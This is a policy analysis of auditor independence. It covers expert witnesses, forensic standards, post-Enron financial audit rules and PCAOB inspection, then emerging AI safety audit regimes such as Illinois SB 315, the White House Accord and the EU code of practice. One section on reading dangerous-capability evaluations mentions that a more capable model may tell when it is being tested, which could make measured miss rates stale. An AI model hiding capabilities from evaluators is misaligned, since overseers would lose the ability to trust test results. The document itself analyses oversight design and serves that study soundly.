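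A declared duty may do little about a bias the expert doesn't notice, and a reminder of the duty made no difference in Short's small experiment. Other parts of the English rules don't depend on the expert's self-control.

An expert's report must state the substance of all material instructions, including spoken ones. If a lawyer asks an engineer to examine only the brakes of a crashed car, the other side learns from the report that the engineer did not examine the steering. The other side normally cannot demand the original instructions or question the expert about them, but the court can allow this if it has reasonable grounds to think the summary is inaccurate or incomplete.

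**A single joint expert.** When both sides want expert evidence on the same issue, the court may order them to share one expert. If they cannot agree on whom to appoint, the court can choose from a list or set another method of selection. Each side may instruct the expert but must send the other a copy of its instructions. Both are normally liable for the fee, which the court can require them to pay into court beforehand. These rules remove most of the expert's reason to favour one side. Because nobody sees a second opinion, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35* requires judges to consider whether experts are likely to disagree about the issue. Any expert's report, joint or not, must summarise the range of opinion where there is one.

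The rules still allow opinion shopping. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) applies the duty to the court to experts who prepare evidence, but not to those who only advise a party. A client can therefore consult one adviser privately and then consult another if the advice is unwelcome.

Criminal cases in England and Wales have a separate regulator. The first version of its code came into force in October 2023 and, according to Hansard (2025), the record of debates in Parliament, was the first statutory code of its kind in the world. The second version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025), requires any reward for a practitioner to be independent of the outcome of the case. Under the code, laboratories should withhold irrelevant information where it could bias a stage of the work. They must make the limits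 of an examination clear to the justice system and report to the regulator any failure that could affect a case. The Forensic Capability Network (2026), a police body, reminds practitioners for both the prosecution and the defence that they must declare whether they complied with the code.

### How well the standards have worked

Good standards have not stopped courts from admitting weak evidence. Police and prosecutors used fingerprints for more than a century before anyone ran suitable studies of the error rate. The first properly designed black-box study of firearms analysis came after 2009, although examiners had long claimed near-perfect accuracy. By the time of the PCAST report, DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted people, and many of their cases involved faulty forensic testimony.

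Overstatement was common even where a method had some value. The FBI and the Department of Justice reviewed old cases in which FBI examiners had compared hairs under a microscope. In the initial results, examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where prosecutors used their testimony against a defendant at trial. Many practitioners do not know their own field's error rate. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey by Murrie and colleagues in which 79% of 183 forensic examiners could not give a source for their error-rate estimate.

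According to *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023), a law review article, the party offering an expert has always had to prove that the testimony is reliable, but courts did not apply this burden consistently. The rule-makers' note to the 2023 amendment, quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, attributes an "incorrect application" of the rule to "many courts". The amendment therefore mostly restated what judges should already have been doing.

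The rule-makers also declined to set detailed scientific standards. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, PCAST's co-chair, asked the committee for a note on when forensic testimony is valid. When he learned that a note had to accompany a rule change, he asked whether the committee could "change a comma" as an excuse to write one. The committee could not do this, because a note may only explain the change it accompanies.

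DNA evidence shows how a court's refusal to admit evidence can lead to better methods. Early laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding whether two DNA patterns matched, and in 1989 a New York court refused to admit their results. Scientists then worked together on better methods, which are now the standard for judging the rest of forensic science. Fingerprint and firearms examiners could get their evidence admitted without validation studies, so they had much less reason to run them.

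### Reading an AI evaluation in layers

Suppose outside testers spend five days trying to get a new AI model to help plan the production of a dangerous virus. The model fails every task, and the testers' report concludes that the model could not meaningfully help a novice.

**Does the method work in general?** Forensic scientists worry most about false matches, because these can convict innocent people. For a test that found nothing, the important figure is the miss rate, meaning how often such tests overlook a capability that is really there. Researchers could measure it by building models with a known but hidden ability and counting how many testing teams fail to find it. If the teams found the ability in all n trials, the true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

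1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test has no misses in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 14%. Getting that limit below 1% takes roughly 300 trials without a miss. The miss rate greatly affects what a reader should conclude from a clean result. If 20% of models have a dangerous capability and the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has the capability to about 3% when the miss rate is 14%, but only to 13% when the miss rate is 60%.

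Current practice mostly fails here because testers rarely publish a miss rate. Their tests may well give repeatable scores, but repeatability does not show how accurately a test rules out a capability. Validation would also go out of date quickly. PCAST expects validation samples to resemble the evidence in the case, and a miss rate measured on last year's models may not hold for a more capable model that can tell when it is being tested.

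Current practice partly meets the requirement that testers apply a method properly. Good reports state which version of the model the testers used, with which tools and for how long. But a method validated with three weeks of testing is not valid for a five-day test. AI testers have no equivalent of an independent proficiency test, and they usually know the developer's view of the model before they start. When the test questions are secret, other scientists cannot check the work in detail.

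**Does the conclusion stay within the evidence?** The testers can safely write that the model failed these tasks in five days with these tools. Their conclusion that it could not help a novice goes beyond that evidence, and without a miss rate nobody can say how far. "Inconclusive" would often be more accurate, but that finding is of little use to a developer waiting to release a model. Careful auditors do limit their claims, so practice is better on this question than on general validity.

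## Independence rules in financial auditing

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients. Another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted an even larger fraud in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month.

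Under the Act, an American public company still hires and pays its own auditor, as companies do in most of the world. Lawmakers tried instead to reduce the influence that this payment gives the company. Some of their rules act on one side of DeAngelo's inequality by reducing what an auditor can gain by pleasing a client, while others act on the other side by raising the chance or the consequences of getting caught.

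In the United States, the Act works alongside the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01. According to Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, the rule is meant to make auditors independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) covers audits of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a worldwide code, which binds auditors only where a country or professional body adopts it.

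| Limit | United States | European Union | IESBA Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before a partner must leave the audit | 5 for the lead and reviewing partners, 7 for other audit partners | 7 | 7 |
| Years before that partner may return | 5 for the lead and reviewing partners, 2 for others | 3 | 5 for the lead partner, 3 for the reviewer, 2 for others |
| Years before the whole firm must leave | No limit | 10, or up to 20 with a public tender and 24 with joint auditors | No limit |
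| Wait before taking a senior job at the client | 1 year | 2 years for key partners, under a companion directive | Until the client has issued audited accounts for at least 12 months in which the person had no part |
| Cap on fees for other services | None | 70% of average audit fees | None |
| Share of the firm's income from one client | No fixed percentage | 15% | 15% |

### Who hires the auditor

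Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. Its members are directors who take no consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. This arrangement is meant to keep control of the auditor away from the executives who prepare the accounts. A finance chief who dislikes an auditor's objection can complain to the committee but has no formal power to dismiss the auditor.

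According to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, a European audit committee recommending a new auditor must also run a tender, give the board at least two candidates and justify its preference. The tender may not exclude small firms, defined as those that earned less than 15% of the audit fees paid by the country's public-interest entities in the previous year.

Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports*, studied American companies whose auditors had just issued a going-concern opinion, an especially unwelcome warning that the company might not survive the coming year. Companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards if more of the audit committee's members had no ties to the company. This fits the case for independence rules, though companies that choose independent directors may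 also be better behaved in other ways.

Audit committees with the formal power to hire auditors don't always control the decision. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors. Many thought audit committees had become more active and expert since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that management was often still the driving force behind the appointment and dismissal of auditors.

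### What else the auditor may sell

Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit. According to a summary by the software company SailPoint, these include bookkeeping, financial system design, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management and legal services. Most of these would have the auditor checking its own work or acting for the managers it is supposed to check. Auditors may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it in advance. If advance approval for a service was overlooked, the committee may approve it late, as long as such services total no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year.

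The European list of banned services is longer. Legalblog.ie's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* also describes a cap on fees for permitted services, set at 70% of average past audit fees once the auditor has supplied such services for three years or more. If Enron's audit fee had been steady at $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million, well below the $27 million Andersen received. The IESBA Code has no such cap but forbids any service to a public-interest entity that might leave the auditor reviewing its own work.

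Rule 2-01 also bars audit partners from earning bonuses for selling other services to the company under audit, and bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result.

Researchers have had trouble showing that consulting fees make auditors more lenient. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used fee figures that the SEC had just required companies to publish. Companies that bought more consulting from their auditors more often narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash nor normal business explains, which researchers treat as a sign of manipulated accounts.

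Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* and found that much of this result depended on the method used to estimate the accruals. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked directly at auditors' decisions. Among 1,158 financially distressed companies, those that paid their auditors more for other work were no less likely to receive a going-concern opinion.

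The type of service may matter more than the total fees. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used confidential fee records to compare companies that later had to correct their accounts with companies that did not. Fees for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, both of which Congress later banned, had no consistent link with corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful about the business from the tax work.

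None of this settles the question, because companies choose how much consulting to buy. A company taking over a rival may need a lot of advice and have unusual accounts that year, even if nothing has corrupted its auditor. The case for the ban therefore rests more on how such payments look, and on general evidence about conflicts of interest, than on a demonstrated improvement in audits.

### How long the auditor may stay

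Rotation limits how much an auditor can gain from future business with a client. A partner who must leave after five years has less to lose by upsetting the company in the fifth year, and knows that a successor will soon read the audit file. If only the partner changes, the audit firm keeps its knowledge of the client but also its income from the client, and it loses both if the client must change firms.

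The best evidence for partner rotation comes from China. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used records of the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts, which outsiders normally don't see. Auditors required corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This is consistent with partners taking more care when a colleague is about to inherit their work, and with newcomers noticing things their predecessors had accepted.

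Results for replacing the whole firm are less encouraging. Italy has required this since the 1970s, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that outgoing firms there charged 7% more than normal in their final year. Incoming firms charged 16% less in their first year, although they worked 17% more hours, and later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount, which is the low-balling DeAngelo described. The quality of reported earnings was also lower in an auditor's first three years than later.

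A new audit firm can miss things while it learns the client's business. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that accounting fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit relationship, and found no increase after many years. *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera, 2009) studied Spain, which required rotation for a time, and found no sign that the requirement made auditors more willing to issue going-concern opinions on distressed companies.

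Section 207 of the Act, as listed by GovInfo, required only a study of firm rotation. Congress's audit agency did the study and concluded in 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits. Nearly all the largest accounting firms expected rotation to raise first-year audit costs by more than 20%. The firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but the Italian figures on working hours suggest they were roughly right about the extra work.

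### Changing jobs and depending on one client

An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to be agreeable, so American companies may not give a senior financial reporting job to someone who worked on their audit until a year has passed. This rule would not have stopped Richard Causey's move from Andersen, Enron's auditor, to Enron. He left Andersen in 1991 and was Enron's chief accounting officer when it collapsed. The one-year wait deters auditors from bargaining for a job during the audit, but does little about a new executive's friendships with former colleagues.

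Two studies of auditors who move to client companies had different results. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found larger unexplained accruals at companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005), in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, found no loss of earnings quality at companies that hired a finance executive from their auditor, compared with companies that hired from elsewhere.

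EU rules and the IESBA Code also limit the share of income an audit firm may get from one client. In the EU, a firm that earns more than 15% of its income from one public-interest entity for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15%, the firm may continue for at most two more years. The IESBA Code requires an outside accountant to review the audit after two years above 15%, and normally requires the firm to resign after five.

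These caps protect against a small firm's dependence on one large client. They would not have applied to Andersen, because the $52 million it received from Enron was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, which exceeded $8 billion. Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit, but the caps do not measure dependence at those levels. Such dependence does not always lead to leniency, however. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2001) found that the largest firms' local offices were, if anything, stricter with their more important clients, perhaps because a failed audit of those clients would damage the firm most.

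### Pressure and dismissal

Under section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's officers and directors may not coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. When the SEC put this into a rule, it gave examples of what might count, including offering the auditor a job or a consulting contract, threatening to cancel the audit over an accounting dispute, and trying to have a partner removed for objecting. The SEC does not have to show that the pressure worked.

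According to Counsel Stack's *17 CFR § 240.10a-2*, an auditor breaks the law if it is not independent under the SEC's rules on matters such as employment, banned services and partner rotation. The auditor can therefore be penalized even if nobody finds an error in the accounts.

A company can still change auditors, but securities law requires it to report the change within four business days and describe any disagreements with the old auditor over the past two years. The old auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with that account. These disclosures make opinion shopping visible but don't prevent it, since a company can leave over a disagreement that both sides choose not to report. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated that British companies would have received more unfavourable reports if they had made the opposite decision about whether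 to switch auditors, which suggests that they were shopping successfully.

### Inspection by an outside board

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. For auditors of public companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation created by Congress. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. A levy, charged mainly to public companies in proportion to their size, pays for most of its work, so the inspectors do not rely on the firms they inspect for income.

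The evidence for inspection is stronger than for the other rules. *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (Blocker, 2025) summarises research finding that inspections drove low-quality firms out of the market and made auditors more willing to issue going-concern opinions. One of the studies, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011), found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Their audits had been worse than those of the firms that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from the next auditor. But the Act changed many things at once, so the study can't show that inspection alone caused these results.

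*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) came closer to isolating the effect of inspections. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments did not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. The inspectable auditors issued more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before inspections began. Other improvements in the countries that admitted inspectors could also explain the results, but only if they happened at about the time inspections began.

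Investors appear to read the inspection reports. Blocker cites Offermanns and Peek's finding that share prices moved up to nearly 30% as much after these reports as after earnings announcements.

Auditors can also try to evade scrutiny when their work is inspected. In the mid-2010s, KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits it was about to inspect, so that KPMG's auditors could review those files before the inspectors did. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by staff on training exams.

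### The oversight board in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025. In May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC. Blocker explains that the Senate's parliamentarian ruled the plan ineligible in June, because budget bills of this kind may contain only measures that directly affect federal spending or revenue. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that abolition would cut spending by $3.2 billion and fees by $3.3 billion over ten years, so there was no clear saving.

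The PCAOB survived, but with new leadership and less money. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*. In January 2026, the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, along with three other new members. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* reports that he spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the firms he now oversees. His career there gives him inside knowledge of how audits go wrong, but it is also the kind of tie that independence rules are meant to limit.

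The PCAOB's budget was $399.7 million in 2025 and $362.1 million in 2026, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). That would be about 12% less than in 2025.

The board has also relaxed QC 1000, a new standard that requires each audit firm to run a system for catching its own failures. The original version would have required firms with more than 100 public clients to bring in at least one outsider who could judge that system independently (CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*). The PCAOB (2026) dropped this requirement in September, citing costs among its reasons for the changes. The SEC approved the amended standard in early November, and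 it takes effect on 15 December 2026.

Inspections are also due to change. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (June 2026), Logothetis said that inspectors now examine a non-statistical sample of audits and infer from it how well a firm works. Such a sample can't give a failure rate for the whole firm. He wants inspectors to concentrate on the firm's quality control system and use individual audits to check it. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, thinks this could be tougher on firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

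The public could learn less from inspections that concentrate on quality control. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the board must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, so more of the findings could end up in the secret part of the report. Logothetis says he doesn't intend this and wants findings about individual audits to become clearer.

The SEC's independence rules are also under review. In *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, Ho (2026) quotes Hohl's denial that the review aims to weaken them. Hohl wants rules that suit a market in which private equity firms are buying stakes in accounting firms. The Center for Audit Quality reports that the SEC will not propose any new rule before 2027, so the American limits in the table still stood in late 2026.

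### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea goes further than the United States or Europe by periodically taking the choice of auditor away from companies. It amended its audit law in 2017, after an accounting scandal at the shipbuilder Daewoo. Once a listed company has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row, a government commission designates one for the next three. The first designations applied to accounts for 2020.

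In South Korea, the company still pays the designated auditor but doesn't choose it, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the auditor and who paid. The South Korean auditor knows that the company can't dismiss it for being strict, and that being lenient probably won't keep it in the job beyond three years. It also faces no rival bids during its term, and Korean companies have complained of much higher fees. A short, guaranteed term may give the auditor less reason to learn the business thoroughly.

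Most evidence on auditor designation comes from an older version of the Korean system. Since about 1990, Korean regulators have been able to impose an auditor on companies they consider likely to manipulate their accounts. *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) found that these companies had lower discretionary accruals than companies that chose their own auditors. Regulators had picked them because they looked risky, so one would have expected higher accruals. But a company that knows it is under suspicion may behave better whoever audits it.

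That result may not carry over to routine designation, which covers companies under no suspicion. Each company also gets a new auditor when it loses its choice, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of designation with that of rotation. In 2024, Korean regulators said they planned to temporarily exempt companies with exemplary audit governance from designation, in response to complaints about cost.

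### What the rules depend on

These rules all depend on settled accounting criteria. Because the standards specify when a sale counts, an inspector can tell an auditor that it was wrong to let a company record one in December. Companies sometimes have to correct and republish their accounts, which gives researchers and courts a record of failed audits. Much of accounting still requires judgement, and the rules work less well there, as Moore and colleagues' experiment with ambiguous cases suggests.

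Independence rules also depend on a good supply of trained auditors. A large multinational can realistically use only four firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. Suppose one of them has reached its ten-year limit, another designed the company's financial systems and a third earns too much from consulting for the company to give that work up. That leaves one candidate and no competition for the tender. Ho reports that an audit committee's chairman and another member told Hohl that the independence rules had left their company with no choice of auditor. Each new restriction on conflicts makes this shortage worse.

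Investors who lose money can sue an auditor that approved misleading accounts. In 1999 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $335 million to shareholders of Cendant, a travel and property company whose accounts it had audited. Few consulting contracts are worth the risk of a settlement that large. Liability also gives outsiders a reason to investigate, and a court can order an auditor to hand over its working papers.

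Finally, the audit has to be compulsory. American law has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor must find another and explain the change. If audits were optional, the company could stop having them, and every rule that makes auditors stricter would give it another reason to stop.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting more companies from another Sarbanes-Oxley requirement, that an auditor test their internal financial controls. King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that companies in the top size class would still need the test, but the threshold for that class would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. Most US-listed companies would be exempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing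 of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). Managers of exempt companies would still have to report on the controls. Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees they could lose if the SEC eases its post-Enron rules, according to a Financial Times report cited in Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026).

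## What AI laws and standards now say about auditor independence and scope

Illinois will be the first American state to require safety audits of the largest AI developers, which must commission one every year from 2028. Most other laws and standards adopted since 2025 are voluntary or let someone else decide whether to audit. They also differ in who picks the auditor, who pays, which ties they prohibit, what the auditor must examine, who sees the full report and who oversees the auditor.

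### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July 2026. Its audit duty applies to developers that build very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. The duty begins a year after the Act takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

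The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not expressly prohibit any other ties, such as a firm auditing safety controls it designed for the developer six months earlier, or an auditor discussing a job at the developer during the audit. However, the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit team and explain how the auditor manages them.

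Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which AI safety still lacks. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act describes a profession that does not exist.

The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks and is following it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer sets the framework's danger thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds can pass the audit if it keeps to them.

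The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may widen the audit. An auditor could reasonably ask for evidence that a risk the developer calls low is low. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a cautious auditor might check only that the developer had some basis for its claim.

Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may make them read the materials on its premises, limit their notes and forbid copies. Charnock and colleagues recommend compromises of this kind over refusing access. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue for it.

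The developer receives the finished report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the Act allows the same redactions when they ask for the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, which would help the state's attorney general if a case went to court.

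No state body licenses, inspects or disciplines the auditors. Only the attorney general can sue, and the developer, not the auditor, pays the penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act also has no rule on dismissing an auditor. A developer that replaced its auditor before receiving the final report would apparently have to publish only the second auditor's report.

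### Other states and Congress

The frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no comparable audit duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California has instead begun to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes two measures from 2026 in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditing bodies. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

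Illinois requires audits but doesn't regulate auditors, while California does the reverse. Several of the largest developers are based in California, so its registry may cover many of the auditors they hire to comply with Illinois law. But registration alone is little evidence of an auditor's quality. Quality will depend on the standards, which the working groups still have to write.

Congress is considering three stronger bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before any such model's release. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Illinois may let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires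 independent audits at least roughly as strict.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- The company runs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
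- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing under Sarbanes-Oxley, except that the board committee need not hire the auditor. The committee receives the auditor's report, but the company commits to hiring the auditor and could leave the choice to the executives who run the controls. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the report or send it to the government.

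The Accord does not define "independent". Desai warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, because nothing specifies who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Both auditors would gain from such rules, but the argument about competitors is consistent with the cheap, inaccurate reports that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

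The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists "police yourselves" as one of the meeting's three terms, along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

In early December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The hiring deadline falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors may have to apply. An auditor hired that early could press for stricter standards, but would then be judging controls it had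 helped to shape.

### The European Union's code and the Commission's own evaluations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to testing their models for these risks and to having independent outside evaluators test them too.

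A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could apply often.

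The developer picks the evaluator and must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office. The code describes in some detail the expertise and information security an evaluator needs. It is much less specific about independence, and sets no waiting period for former employees or limit on consulting. It is more demanding about access. Developers promise to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without permission.

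Developers must send the AI Office evaluators' available reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. Because developers negotiate those agreements, they can influence what the AI Office receives.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may do so when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can use its own staff or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI provider. The developer does not choose the evaluator or decide what it examines.

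The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, says a draft of the detailed rules would go further and cover model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Institute argues that spelling this out would also reduce the risk of long legal battles over what the Commission may see. Under these terms, an evaluator could ask for more access than OpenAI's embedded assessors received.

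These powers could weaken sponsor bias even if the Commission seldom used them, because a developer would know that a second team might examine the same model on different terms. But such evaluations are exceptional, and the strict independence rule may leave few experts to choose from, because many of the people who know these models best have recently worked for a developer or depend on one for access.

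### A working precedent for platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit of whether they meet their legal duties, which include reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content. The company chooses the auditor, as developers will in Illinois, but the EU's terms are stricter in several ways.

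The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the next 12. It must not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or take a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer spoken and written questions, and not unduly influence the audit.

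Every report ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the Commission's detailed rules, failure on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so an auditor cannot offset a serious fault with good results elsewhere. If the auditor could not examine something, its report must explain why. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify rejecting them.

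The complete report goes to the Commission and a national regulator. The platform publishes a version within three months and may remove confidential details, but must explain the removals to the regulators. The Commission can demand information directly from the auditor. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

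Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act shows that a law can let the client choose and pay its auditor and still get an unredacted report to the regulator. It is weaker evidence that such audits can avoid sponsor bias, because a platform that dislikes its auditor can hire another the next year, and no body regularly inspects the auditors' work. The duty to reduce risk is also open-ended, so the auditor has to decide how much reduction is enough.

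### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has written its own standard. *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* covers the evaluator's independence, its access and what it tells readers about the terms of its work. Evaluators apply it to themselves and publish a completed checklist. The company under review may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares the company or a competitor holds in it and any staff on the evaluation who also work for either.

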